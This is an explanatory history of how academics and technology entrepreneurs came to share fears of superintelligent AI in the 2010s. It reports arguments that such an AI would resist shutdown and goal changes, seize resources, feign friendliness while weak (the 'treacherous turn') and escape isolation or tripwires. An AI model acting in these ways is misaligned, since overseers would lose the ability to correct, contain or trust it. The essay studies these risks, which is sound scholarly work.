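# How academics and technology entrepreneurs came to share a fear of superintelligent AI in the 2010s

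## The fear of superintelligent AI and the two groups that voiced it

Between about 2009 and 2019, some university researchers and technology entrepreneurs warned that artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people could do catastrophic harm, possibly including human extinction. People from both groups advised the same institutes and signed the same documents. The best known of these documents is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). By 11 January, its signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, and all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a research centre in Cambridge.

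People still dispute whether the two groups feared the same thing, and the letter does little to settle the question. Its signatories called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and it does not contain the words "superintelligence" or "extinction". A professor who wanted more reliable software and an investor who expected disaster could both have signed it in good faith. Hawking had warned the month before that AI could end humanity, as ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"* noted, and Musk had spoken of "a dangerous outcome". DeepMind's founders were trying to build roughly the kind of machine that worried Hawking and Musk.

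### What the warnings were about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people at most or all intellectual tasks. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2002, according to a 2023 profile of Legg in TIME. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest, so a chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did most to establish the word's meaning, deliberately left open how anyone might build a superintelligence, as Burden (2023) notes in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*.

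The usual explanation of how AGI would lead to superintelligence is the intelligence explosion, an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, published in 1965. Good imagined a machine that surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could do the same, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

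That argument becomes a reason for fear only with a further assumption, which in most versions of the worry is misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues goals that differ from those its makers or users intended. Good himself thought that human survival depended on building the machine. The novelist Vernor Vinge took up the idea in a 1993 essay and wrote of possible human extinction, whereas the futurist Ray Kurzweil made rapid machine progress the centre of a very optimistic forecast.

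In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for *The New York Times*, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2013) asked readers to imagine a machine with the simple goal of producing flat-pack furniture. A modestly capable machine would schedule deliveries better, but a far more capable one might work out that production is limited by timber, electricity and land, all of which people are using for other things. Its owners assumed that people would survive, but nobody made that part of its goal. This could go badly even if the machine had no malice or consciousness. Price had made the same point in 2012, when the University of Cambridge announced his new research centre, by noting that people are driving gorillas towards extinction not out of hostility but by arranging the environment to suit themselves.

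Concentration of control, in which one person, company or state commands the most powerful AI, is a separate worry from misalignment, in which nobody controls the system. The two are easily confused because both end with a dangerous machine. A perfectly obedient superintelligence would solve misalignment but might make concentration of control much worse. The remedies also differ. Someone afraid of misalignment may want very few organisations to build advanced AI, slowly and carefully, while someone afraid of a monopoly may want to start a rival.

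Existential risk is the broadest of these terms. It covers any risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential, so a permanent worldwide tyranny would count even if it killed no one. Price used a looser definition, catastrophic risks to the species that are "our fault", which leaves out asteroids and volcanoes. Under both definitions, AI is one risk among several. Price met a Cambridge zoologist who worried most about engineered bacteria and found the AI risk comparatively far-fetched. Belonging to an institute for existential risk is therefore weak evidence that a person feared AI in particular.

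### Who belonged to which group

The prominent academics who voiced this fear were Bostrom, Price, Russell, Hawking, the cosmologist Martin Rees and the physicist Max Tegmark. Russell is the only AI researcher among the six. The others were philosophers and physicists interested in the long-term future, and Price wrote that he claimed no great expertise on AI. The early academic warnings about AI therefore came mostly from outside AI departments.

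The entrepreneurs were company founders and investors. Musk became the most famous of them, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped build Skype, was among the earliest and most active.

Many of the important figures were not clearly either academics or entrepreneurs. Peter Norvig was director of research at Google and also co-wrote the standard AI textbook with Russell. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, signed the 2015 letter with two affiliations, the University of Toronto and Google. Legg moved between industry and academia. He was working as a software engineer when he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and concluded that human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2028. He took this seriously enough to begin a doctorate in Switzerland in 2003, and his thesis was *Machine super intelligence* (2008). He then took a research post at University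 College London, where he met Demis Hassabis, and in 2010 the two founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Legg could be counted as an academic in 2009 and an entrepreneur in 2010, though his beliefs had not changed. It seems better to treat industry researchers, scientists who work for companies, as belonging partly to both groups.

Some of the people who voiced this fear worked outside both universities and companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. The institute first aimed to build advanced AI and only later turned to the dangers. Yudkowsky argued his case mainly in online essays, and he had neither a professor's standing nor an entrepreneur's wealth. Tallinn, who supported the institute's ideas, remembered its staff as "a bunch of weird people". They don't fit easily into either of the two groups, though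 a good deal of the argument began with them. Even Legg's thesis has a link to this circle, since it won the Canadian Singularity Institute research prize, according to TEDAI's speaker biography *The Transformative Potential of AGI*.

Seven organisations recur throughout the history:

- The Future of Humanity Institute was a research group at the University of Oxford that Bostrom founded in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, including threats from advanced AI.
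- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the name that Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute adopted in early 2013.
- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is the Cambridge centre that Price, Rees and Tallinn set up in 2012 to study technological threats to human survival.
- The Future of Life Institute is a campaigning and grant-making body whose founders, as Gizmodo listed them, were Tallinn, Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre.
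- DeepMind is the London company that Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman founded to develop AGI, and Google bought it in 2014.
- OpenAI is the San Francisco laboratory that Musk, Sam Altman and others started in December 2015, at first as a non-profit, with the stated aim of developing AI for everyone's benefit.
- Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and became a leading funder of AI safety, the field concerned with preventing severe harm from advanced AI.

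These bodies overlapped considerably. Tallinn co-founded two of them and invested in a third, DeepMind. Musk and Hawking advised CSER and sat on the Future of Life Institute's scientific advisory board, alongside Rees and Bostrom. So when CSER and the Future of Life Institute issued similar warnings, many of the same people were behind both.

### Why the question came to seem less remote

Advances in neural networks were part of the background. These programs, which learn from examples through many simple connected units, had existed for decades without living up to early hopes. Around 2012 better hardware allowed researchers to make them much larger and "deeper" (with more layers), and the results in image recognition improved sharply. Networks then learned to play Atari video games at human level, and in 2016 one beat a world champion at Go. The computing power behind the leading systems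 had doubled roughly every two years from 1960 to 2010. According to one estimate that Burden reproduces, it then doubled every 5.7 months until around 2015. None of these systems could do much outside its own task, but researchers who had dismissed AGI as a matter for later centuries now had some reason to reconsider.

The worry predates the deep learning breakthroughs of 2012, however, so deep learning helps to explain why it found a larger audience after that year but not where it came from. Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000, and DeepMind dates from 2010. In August 2011 Tallinn told a conference in Copenhagen that AI superior to humans might wipe them out, and that he had no doubt such AI was coming soon. *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), an account written the next day on the physics blog Backreaction, records a sympathetic listener who had no idea what to reply.

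### Three things that "convergence" can mean

The claim that academics and entrepreneurs converged on a fear of superintelligence may mean that they came to hold the same belief, that they held it for the same reasons, or only that they backed the same action. Each can happen without the others. CSER's founding is a good case because its three founders left a record of their views.

Tallinn, Price and Rees certainly acted together, but their beliefs were further apart. In a taxi in Copenhagen in 2011, Tallinn told Price that he thought himself as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price later wrote that he had not seen a strong case for being "quite as pessimistic", though he saw no good grounds for confidence either, and that Tallinn was not always so gloomy. Rees gave most of his attention to biotechnology. In his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, he had placed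 Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond the "visionary fringe" and likened belief in a coming singularity, their word for runaway technological change, to belief in the Rapture. He may well have softened in the nine years between the book and CSER, but his record gives little reason to think he had come to accept Good's argument.

Their reasons differed as well. Tallinn's central idea was that a system in a laboratory could start to improve itself until nobody could turn it off. Price's argument does not depend on such runaway self-improvement. He argued that human intelligence developed under tight biological limits (the brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on very little energy), that this intelligence explains why humans dominate the planet, and that technology will probably overcome those limits. He concluded that life will not go on as usual after that.

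None of this prevented them from founding a centre. Tallinn compared the work to wearing a seat belt, which makes sense even for someone who thinks a crash unlikely. People with very different estimates of a danger can agree on a precaution that is easy to take. Signatures, board seats and donations are therefore good evidence that people acted together, but rather poor evidence that they believed the same things. Historians have to look at what people said to learn what they believed, and at what they argued to learn why, preferably in private as well as in public.

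By Legg's account, signatories of the 2015 letter disagreed about how soon human-level AI would arrive. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, both signed the letter, as did Legg. Legg told TIME that both had considered him "pretty crazy" for expecting human-level AI by about 2028, and that they changed their minds only in 2023. This does not show that Hinton and Bengio were unconcerned when they signed, since a person can think AGI is distant and still think it dangerous.

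### Agreement from a common source

Some academics and some entrepreneurs may have held the same belief for the same reasons. If so, how much the entrepreneurs' view adds to the academics' depends on how the entrepreneurs came to hold it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a careful reader is twice as likely to accept a sound argument as a flawed one. One reader's acceptance then doubles the odds that the argument is sound. If a second reader judges it independently and also accepts it, the odds double again, to four times the original. But if the second reader accepts it only because the first did, and would have done so whether or not it was sound, the odds remain at twice the original.

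Tallinn and Price fall somewhere in between. In Effective Altruism's *Jaan Tallinn Fireside Chat (2018)*, an interview at a conference for people who try to do the most good with their money and time, Tallinn said that Good's idea of self-improving machines had persuaded him, and that he had met it in Yudkowsky's writing on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Tallinn then brought the worry to Price, who already knew the argument but had not been greatly troubled by it. In the taxi, Price was struck that the man making it had his feet "so firmly on the ground in the software business". He later introduced Tallinn to Rees, and CSER followed.

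Tallinn said he checks arguments the way a programmer checks code, looking for bugs, and Price worked out his own case and reached a milder conclusion. Their checking gives some reason to trust the argument, but both men were examining it as someone else had framed it, and a mistaken premise that seemed natural to Yudkowsky could have seemed just as natural to them. People who read the same essays and were unconvinced are also much less likely to appear in a history like this one, which makes the essays look more persuasive than they were.

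The influence of Tallinn's reputation makes it even harder to count two separate verdicts. He said openly that his career had given him a "brand", which he attached to arguments that he believed but that others would not take seriously without one. Price hoped that Cambridge would lend the subject "academic respectability". Tallinn's reputation thus helped to persuade Price, whose university then gave Tallinn's cause more standing. A newspaper reader in 2013 who saw that a founder of Skype and a Cambridge philosopher were both worried would probably have taken this as two independent endorsements, although each relied partly on the other.

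If the two communities reached the same fear separately, historians have to explain the coincidence, and one possible explanation is that the fear was correct. If both got it from Yudkowsky, or later from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, historians have to explain how one argument spread and why it persuaded these readers in particular. Legg is a partial exception, since he traced his forecast to Kurzweil and dated it to around 2000. But Kurzweil was an optimist, so while his book could give Legg a date for human-level AI, the sense of danger had to come from somewhere else, perhaps from Legg's own reasoning.

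## Academic writings: the argument that superintelligence could be catastrophic

### Early warnings that few people took up

Kurzweil could have found the danger he left out in several texts that were already decades old in 2000. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) thought it probable that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He added that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, but he did not explain what they would do with it or why it might go badly.

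The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), came much closer to the modern worry, though his argument did not require a machine cleverer than a person. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) started from checkers programs that learned from past games and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. A machine could therefore do things its designer had not foreseen. Because it worked much faster than people, they might not understand its strategy until the damage was done. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine that had learned to fight a nuclear war from war games might win on points while destroying the country it was defending. If people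 cannot interfere with such a machine once it has started, Wiener wrote, they must be certain they have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) sketched the intelligence explosion three years before the paper that made it famous. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Anyone who managed that could probably build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People could then teach the machine how it worked and ask it to design a better one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He wanted only one such machine to exist, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. He also noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement.

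Good later became much more pessimistic. In a 1998 biographical note, he revisited his claim that human survival depended on the machine and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that he found the note among Good's papers. Good had written it for an award ceremony, but nobody read it aloud there, so it can hardly have influenced anyone before Barrat published it. Barrat also points out that people who quote Good's best-known passage usually drop his condition that the machine be docile. The quotations at organism.earth, for example, end just before it.

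No institute or campaign grew out of these warnings. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) wrote that academics had largely not appreciated Good's article and that the discussion had moved to internet forums, popular books and workshops. The warnings look more like a tradition in retrospect than they did at the time. Muehlhauser (2012), who compiled one of the fullest lists of them in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, ran the Singularity Institute at the time and was looking for predecessors.

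### Two arguments about machines' goals

The argument took its modern form in 2008, in two texts by people working outside universities. One was by Steve Omohundro, a former computer science professor who ran a small company called Self-Aware Systems. He presented *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007) at the first conference on AGI, in Memphis in March 2008. In the paper, he asked what a machine would do if it were good at pursuing a goal and nobody had thought much about the goal. His example was a chess-playing robot. In the talk, which he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said the robot would come to behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" unless its designers were very careful.

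Roughly, the argument is that any system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal has reason to improve its own software if it can, because a better algorithm would help with every later task. It also has reason to make its preferences consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel, and a system that inspected itself would remove such loops. Taken to the limit, these changes would make it behave like the rational agent of economics, which maximises the expected value of a utility function (a rule that assigns a number to each outcome).

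Omohundro then argued that a chess robot should, by its present standards, prevent anyone from changing its goal, because with a different goal it would play less chess. It should also resist being switched off, since it could then play no chess. And it should collect computing time, energy and matter, even if others are using them, because they help with almost any goal. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

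He allowed for exceptions. A machine might benefit from adding a desire for revenge to its own goals, for instance, if showing that desire to its enemies deterred them. A robot whose goal was to increase an internal count of games won might also raise the count directly and stop playing.

An obvious objection is that real chess programs do not behave this way. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, argues that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside the space of moves it searches. Pulling the plug is not a move in chess, so the program cannot represent it or oppose it. This seems right about chess programs, but Omohundro's argument applies to systems that model the effects of their actions on the wider world, including on themselves. He weakened his case by extending it to sufficiently advanced systems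 "of any design". Mark Waser, another writer on AGI, objected in 2008 that intelligent systems would tend towards ethical behaviour.

The second text was Yudkowsky's chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he knew of "no existing major works to cite". This was slightly unfair to Wiener, but probably accurate about the technical literature.

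Much of Yudkowsky's chapter is about people's habit of predicting other minds by imagining themselves in their place. This works well enough among humans because human brains share a common design. Old pulp magazines showed giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses, which assumes that an insect would be attracted to the same things as a man. An AI could be even less like a human than an insect is. Yudkowsky asked readers to picture a map of all possible minds, with humanity in a tiny circle, and warned them not to assume that a clever machine would be kind. He also thought that people underrate intelligence because they associate it with professors. The difference between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the difference between an amoeba and a human, and a mind far above the human range might be as good at persuasion and strategy as at mathematics.

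In Yudkowsky's chapter, disaster happens because builders assemble algorithms that work without quite knowing why, and mistakenly believe the result is friendly. Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher, had proposed machines that would learn to recognise human happiness from faces and voices and then seek to increase it. Yudkowsky answered that the same training might produce a machine that valued pictures of smiling faces. Nobody would be able to tell it from the intended machine while it was weak, but a powerful one might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces.

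Some academics did read the chapter. Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson commented on the draft, and the philosopher Colin Allen wrote a reply when the material reappeared in a Springer volume as Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. Russell and Norvig summarised it in their textbook. In a passage quoted in an archived Wikipedia article, *Friendly artificial intelligence*, they reported Yudkowsky's view that designers should build in friendliness from the start while recognising that their designs may be flawed and that the machine will change as it learns. At least one of the two therefore knew Yudkowsky's argument years before Russell became a prominent advocate of a similar one, so Russell's version cannot count as a wholly separate discovery.

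### What the AI field itself thought in 2009

Most AI researchers either had not heard these arguments or were unmoved by them. The best evidence comes from a panel that the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened in 2008. Its remit included the possible loss of human control over machines and named Good and Vinge as sources of that concern. AAAI lists 25 members, including the co-chairs, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University, as well as Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Oren Etzioni and the philosopher Margaret Boden. Russell, Yudkowsky and Omohundro were not members. After months of discussion by email and phone, 19 of the 25 met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the safety of genetic engineering in 1975.

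In August 2009, Horvitz and Selman's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The subgroup that studied the question suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. Horvitz and Selman wrote that the biologists of 1975 had faced an urgent problem, whereas AI researchers openly called their own field's progress somewhat disappointing.

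The panel still agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could work out how likely one was. Both suggestions resemble what the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2015.

The document is an imperfect record of opinion because it is the co-chairs' summary, with no vote or count of dissenters, and the society's president had picked the panel. Still, if alarm had been widespread among the 25 eminent researchers, the two co-chairs would have been unlikely to report the opposite. In 2009 the academic case for worry had very little support from the people who built AI.

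### Chalmers and the case for an explosion

Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, analyzed the intelligence explosion more carefully than anyone had before. He came to the subject partly through Yudkowsky's circle, having spoken at the Singularity Institute's annual summit in 2009. The following spring he wrote, in a note that Integral Options (2010) reproduced, that he was "still an amateur on these topics".

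His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI as intelligent as people.
2. If there is, there will be AI more intelligent than any person, which he called AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers defended the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, and that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, engineers probably can too. The second premise holds if people produce AI by a method they can keep improving. The third rests on Good's argument. Chalmers added the condition that nothing prevents this, such as a catastrophe, a ban or a lack of interest. He allowed centuries for the first premise to come true.

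The third premise depends on whether the gains shrink from one generation of machines to the next. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, the machines after 50 generations are about 117 times as capable as the first. If each gain is instead half the size of the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the total improvement never passes about 21%, however many generations follow. Machines design better machines in both cases, but only the first is an explosion. Good's definition doesn't establish which pattern real machines would follow. Chalmers recognized this difficulty and argued that steady gains were plausible, but he did not show that they were likely.

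Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that superintelligence is coming. Whether such a machine would be dangerous depends on what it would value. Chalmers wrote that it could want anything if Hume was right that reason serves whatever goals a mind happens to have, but that there is more room for hope if Kant was right that rationality leads to morality. He suggested developing the first systems inside a simulated world, cut off from the real one, although he doubted that people could observe such a world without letting something leak out.

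### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, published in the summer of 2014, joined these pieces into one long argument. Praise from entrepreneurs helped make the book famous. Bostrom acknowledged that many parts of the argument were not new, writing in a passage available on the reading service Bookmate that Good "might have been the first to enunciate the essential aspects" of the intelligence explosion.

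Stripped of its many qualifications, the argument has five steps:

1. At least one route leads to superintelligence. Bostrom considers AI, the emulation of whole brains on computers, biological enhancement, links between brains and computers, and better networks of people. He thinks that machines will go much further than improved humans.
2. Intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal", meaning that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any goal. A superintelligence could devote itself to making paperclips.
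3. Very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. He lists self-preservation, the protection of present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. The list owes a good deal to Omohundro.
4. The first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination.
5. People would therefore have to solve the control problem, which is how to ensure that a superintelligence does what they intend, before they build one. They might not get a second attempt, since a machine with the wrong goals and a decisive lead would prevent them from replacing it.

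Bostrom concluded that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome. He meant that catastrophe would probably follow if people built a superintelligent machine without solving the control problem, and he left open whether they would solve it.

Bostrom divided possible solutions into two families. Some limit what the machine can do, for instance by isolating it or by installing tripwires that shut it down. Others shape its goals, either by writing them down or by having the machine work out what people would wish for on reflection. He found weaknesses in all of them. For example, a machine with the goal of making people smile could paralyse their faces into grins. Testing might not help much either, because a system that understood its situation would have reason to behave well while it was weak and to stop once nobody could oppose it. Bostrom called this a treacherous turn. If he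 is right, good behaviour in the laboratory is weak evidence of how a system will behave later, and engineers can't rely on their usual method of trial and error. His theory is also hard to refute, because it predicts good behaviour until the system is too powerful to oppose.

The first two steps support the conclusion less than readers often suppose. Any one route to superintelligence is enough, so an objection to brain emulation changes little. Orthogonality is only a claim about what is possible. It removes the reassurance that great intelligence brings goodness with it, but it does not establish which goals real developers would produce. Some sceptics accept it readily. Caplan (2016), an economist whom Yudkowsky had challenged to say which premise he rejected, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of Yudkowsky's statement of orthogonality too full of jargon to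 judge.

The argument depends mostly on convergence and the decisive lead. Without convergence, a machine with an odd goal might just be useless, and if it had no decisive lead, its makers, their rivals and other machines would still be able to repair the damage. Whether it gains that lead depends on how fast its intelligence grows. Bostrom expressed this rate as the effort and skill going into the system's design divided by the difficulty of improving it further, which he called recalcitrance. Once the system does most of its own design work, that effort and skill grow with its intelligence. Growth is then exponential if the difficulty stays about the same, but only linear if the difficulty rises in step with intelligence. A project six months ahead of its rivals could gain a decisive lead if the last stretch to superintelligence took a week, but six months would matter very little if it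 took twenty years.

Hanson had disputed this step long before the book appeared. In a series of blog posts in 2008, he and Yudkowsky argued over whether a single project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. MIRI republished the exchange as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson drew on economic history, in which improvement usually comes from many small innovations that spread between firms by trade and imitation. Yudkowsky thought this history was a poor guide to a mind that could rewrite itself, and pointed to the modest biological changes that separate people from chimpanzees. Neither had data on such a machine, because none existed.

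Hanson was also a research associate at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, so one of the argument's most persistent critics belonged to the small circle that produced it. AI researchers had their own objections, many about how remote such machines seemed.

### Russell's version, which needs no explosion

Russell's argument is shorter and closer to ordinary engineering. He made it in a comment for the website Edge in November 2014, and at greater length in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Much of AI consists of optimisation, in which a designer writes down an objective and the machine finds the actions that score highest on it. The objective will usually cover only some of the things people care about. If the machine can score slightly higher by sacrificing something the objective omits, it will do so, often pushing the omitted thing to an extreme.

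Suppose, for example, that a machine divides ten units of effort between speed, *s*, and care, *c*. People value the square root of *s* × *c*, so they want some of each. But the designer has told the machine to maximise *s* alone.

| Speed (*s*) | Care (*c*) | Machine's score | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

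The machine picks *s* = 10 and *c* = 0, which is worth nothing to the people it serves, although an even split would have been worth 5. It has not malfunctioned, and it is not malicious. If it starts from *s* = 2, everyone is pleased at first, because more speed helps until *s* reaches 5. After that, its score keeps rising while the value to people falls, and the last unit of speed reduces that value by more than the previous four combined. A weaker optimiser that got stuck at *s* = 8 would have done much less harm. Greater capability makes the outcome worse here, without the machine ever improving itself.

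The designer could fix this case by requiring at least four units of care. The machine would then choose *s* = 6 and *c* = 4, which is worth about 4.9. But this works only for things the designer remembers to mention, and nobody has a complete list of what people care about. Russell therefore proposed giving up the fixed objective. A machine that was uncertain what people wanted would have reason to ask them, and to let them switch it off, since their wish to switch it off would be evidence that it was making a mistake.

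The example also shows what the argument assumes. Speed and care compete for the same ten units. If the machine could take care without losing speed, it would have no reason to cut care. The example also assumes that nobody intervenes at *s* = 8, when the trouble has become visible. An optimiser with a bad objective is therefore harmful, but it threatens humanity only if it controls a great deal and people cannot correct it. An intelligence explosion could create those conditions, but people could also hand over control gradually because the machines are useful. Hanson could therefore be right about the explosion without refuting Russell's version of the argument, though that version still needs an explanation of why people would fail to take control back.

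Wiener had made most of this argument in 1960. He and Russell both used the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water until it nearly drowns him. But when Russell made the argument in 2014, optimisation was routine work in a very large field, and he had co-written that field's textbook.

### Three physicists and a computer scientist

The argument reached the general public through a newspaper a few months before Bostrom's book and Russell's comment. On 1 May 2014 *The Independent* in Britain published a short article by Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), under a headline that began with Hawking's name. The colleagues were Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics. The film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist who uploads his mind to a computer, had just come out, and the four warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines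 as science fiction might be "our worst mistake in history".

They pointed to self-driving cars, the computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and digital assistants such as Siri, and predicted that the coming decades would make these look minor. Success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, they wrote, but it might also be the last "unless we learn how to avoid the risks" (quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *Are we taking AI seriously enough?*, 2014). They separated two worries that others often confused, arguing that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it. They relied on Good for the idea of an intelligence explosion.

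The article calls for attention and offers little new reasoning. Its practical complaint was that hardly anyone did serious research on these questions outside four non-profit institutes: CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. Co-authors Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were not neutral about these institutes, since all three sat on CSER's advisory board, as Moss (2014) noted when the Cambridge philosophy faculty announced the article, and Tegmark had co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

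Three of the four authors were physicists, according to the biographical notes in *The Independent*. Hawking and Wilczek were known for work on gravity and the strong nuclear force, which gave them no special knowledge of machine learning. Only one of the four was an AI researcher, so a headline about "leading scientists" could easily make readers think the warning came from AI researchers.

But opinion in the field was moving by then. Selman, the panel's former co-chair, recalled in his undated slides *Intelligence Explosion* that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed "too alarmist". Five years later he saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, though he gave no figure. He attributed the change mainly to progress in machine perception, as computers were beginning to see and hear, and mentioned no book or article among the causes. Researchers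 who now thought human-level AI was approaching, he added, disagreed about what to do. Published arguments show who made a case first and how they reasoned, but not how many colleagues accepted it, because readers who are unmoved by an argument rarely say so in print.

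## Public warnings by technology entrepreneurs

### Bill Joy and the case for giving up research

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, warned about intelligent machines in *Wired* magazine in April 2000, before Yudkowsky and Bostrom had published the arguments that made the subject famous. In his essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his unease to a hotel bar in autumn 1998, where he heard Kurzweil tell the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or fuse with them. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, from which Legg later took his date for human-level AI.

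Kurzweil's book was mostly cheerful, but it quoted a long dystopian passage, and Joy found on turning the page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski considered two cases. In the first, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until society is so complex that turning them off would amount to suicide. In the second, people keep control of the machines, but that control is concentrated in a tiny elite that no longer needs anyone else's labour. The first case gives a reason why people might fail to take control back, which Russell's argument would later need.

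Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning. Even in 2000, an entrepreneur's fear came partly from an academic, because Joy found support for this reasoning in a book by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec expected that in a free market superior robots would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live.

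Joy also had his own reasons for concern. He had expected rapid improvement in computer chips to end around 2010, but in 1999 he learned of advances in molecular electronics that could extend it by decades and produce machines a million times as powerful by 2030. He had also learned from a career of trying to make software reliable that engineers overestimate their designs. His greatest concern was self-replication, which he thought robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology all made possible. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a robot, microbe or microscopic machine that copies itself can spread out of control, and a small group could release one without a large factory or rare materials. Joy's fear of these technologies had little to do with misaligned goals.

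Bill Joy proposed relinquishment, in which societies would stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge, as the United States had stopped developing biological weapons. He admitted that relinquishment would be much harder to verify when companies were developing the technology for profit. Brown and Duguid, two writers on technology, replied by recalling the 1950s, when enthusiasts promised a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected an apocalypse.

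### Peter Thiel and the Singularity Summits

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and invested early in Facebook, thought Joy's remedy would lead to the future Joy feared. In a September 2007 interview with Reason, *"Technology Is at the Center"*, he called Joy's view "not even wrong". He argued that if virtuous people gave up these technologies, the Chinese military or terrorist groups might develop them instead, and that only a totalitarian world state could enforce a ban. He wanted free countries to develop these technologies faster.

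Thiel gave this interview at the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised with his financial support. In *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, Abate (2007) expected more than 700 scientists and industry leaders to attend that year and quoted Thiel's concern that "an Orwellian state" could use AI. Thiel told Reason that he backed the institute because its staff were very clever and were working on an important problem that companies, governments and universities all neglected. He would not put a probability on the singularity.

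At these summits, academics and entrepreneurs could hear the argument together years before CSER or the Future of Life Institute existed. *Singularity Summit 2009* (Orban, 2009) reproduced that year's programme, which included Thiel, Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Hanson. Anders Sandberg of Bostrom's institute at Oxford and Chalmers also spoke. According to Reason's *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?*, Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute opened the meeting by explaining that a superintelligence might get rid of people because it had other uses for their matter. When Chalmers proposed a sealed test environment, Kurzweil, a famous optimist, objected that the system could pretend to be friendly until people let it out. His objection is close to the treacherous turn that Bostrom described in his book five years later.

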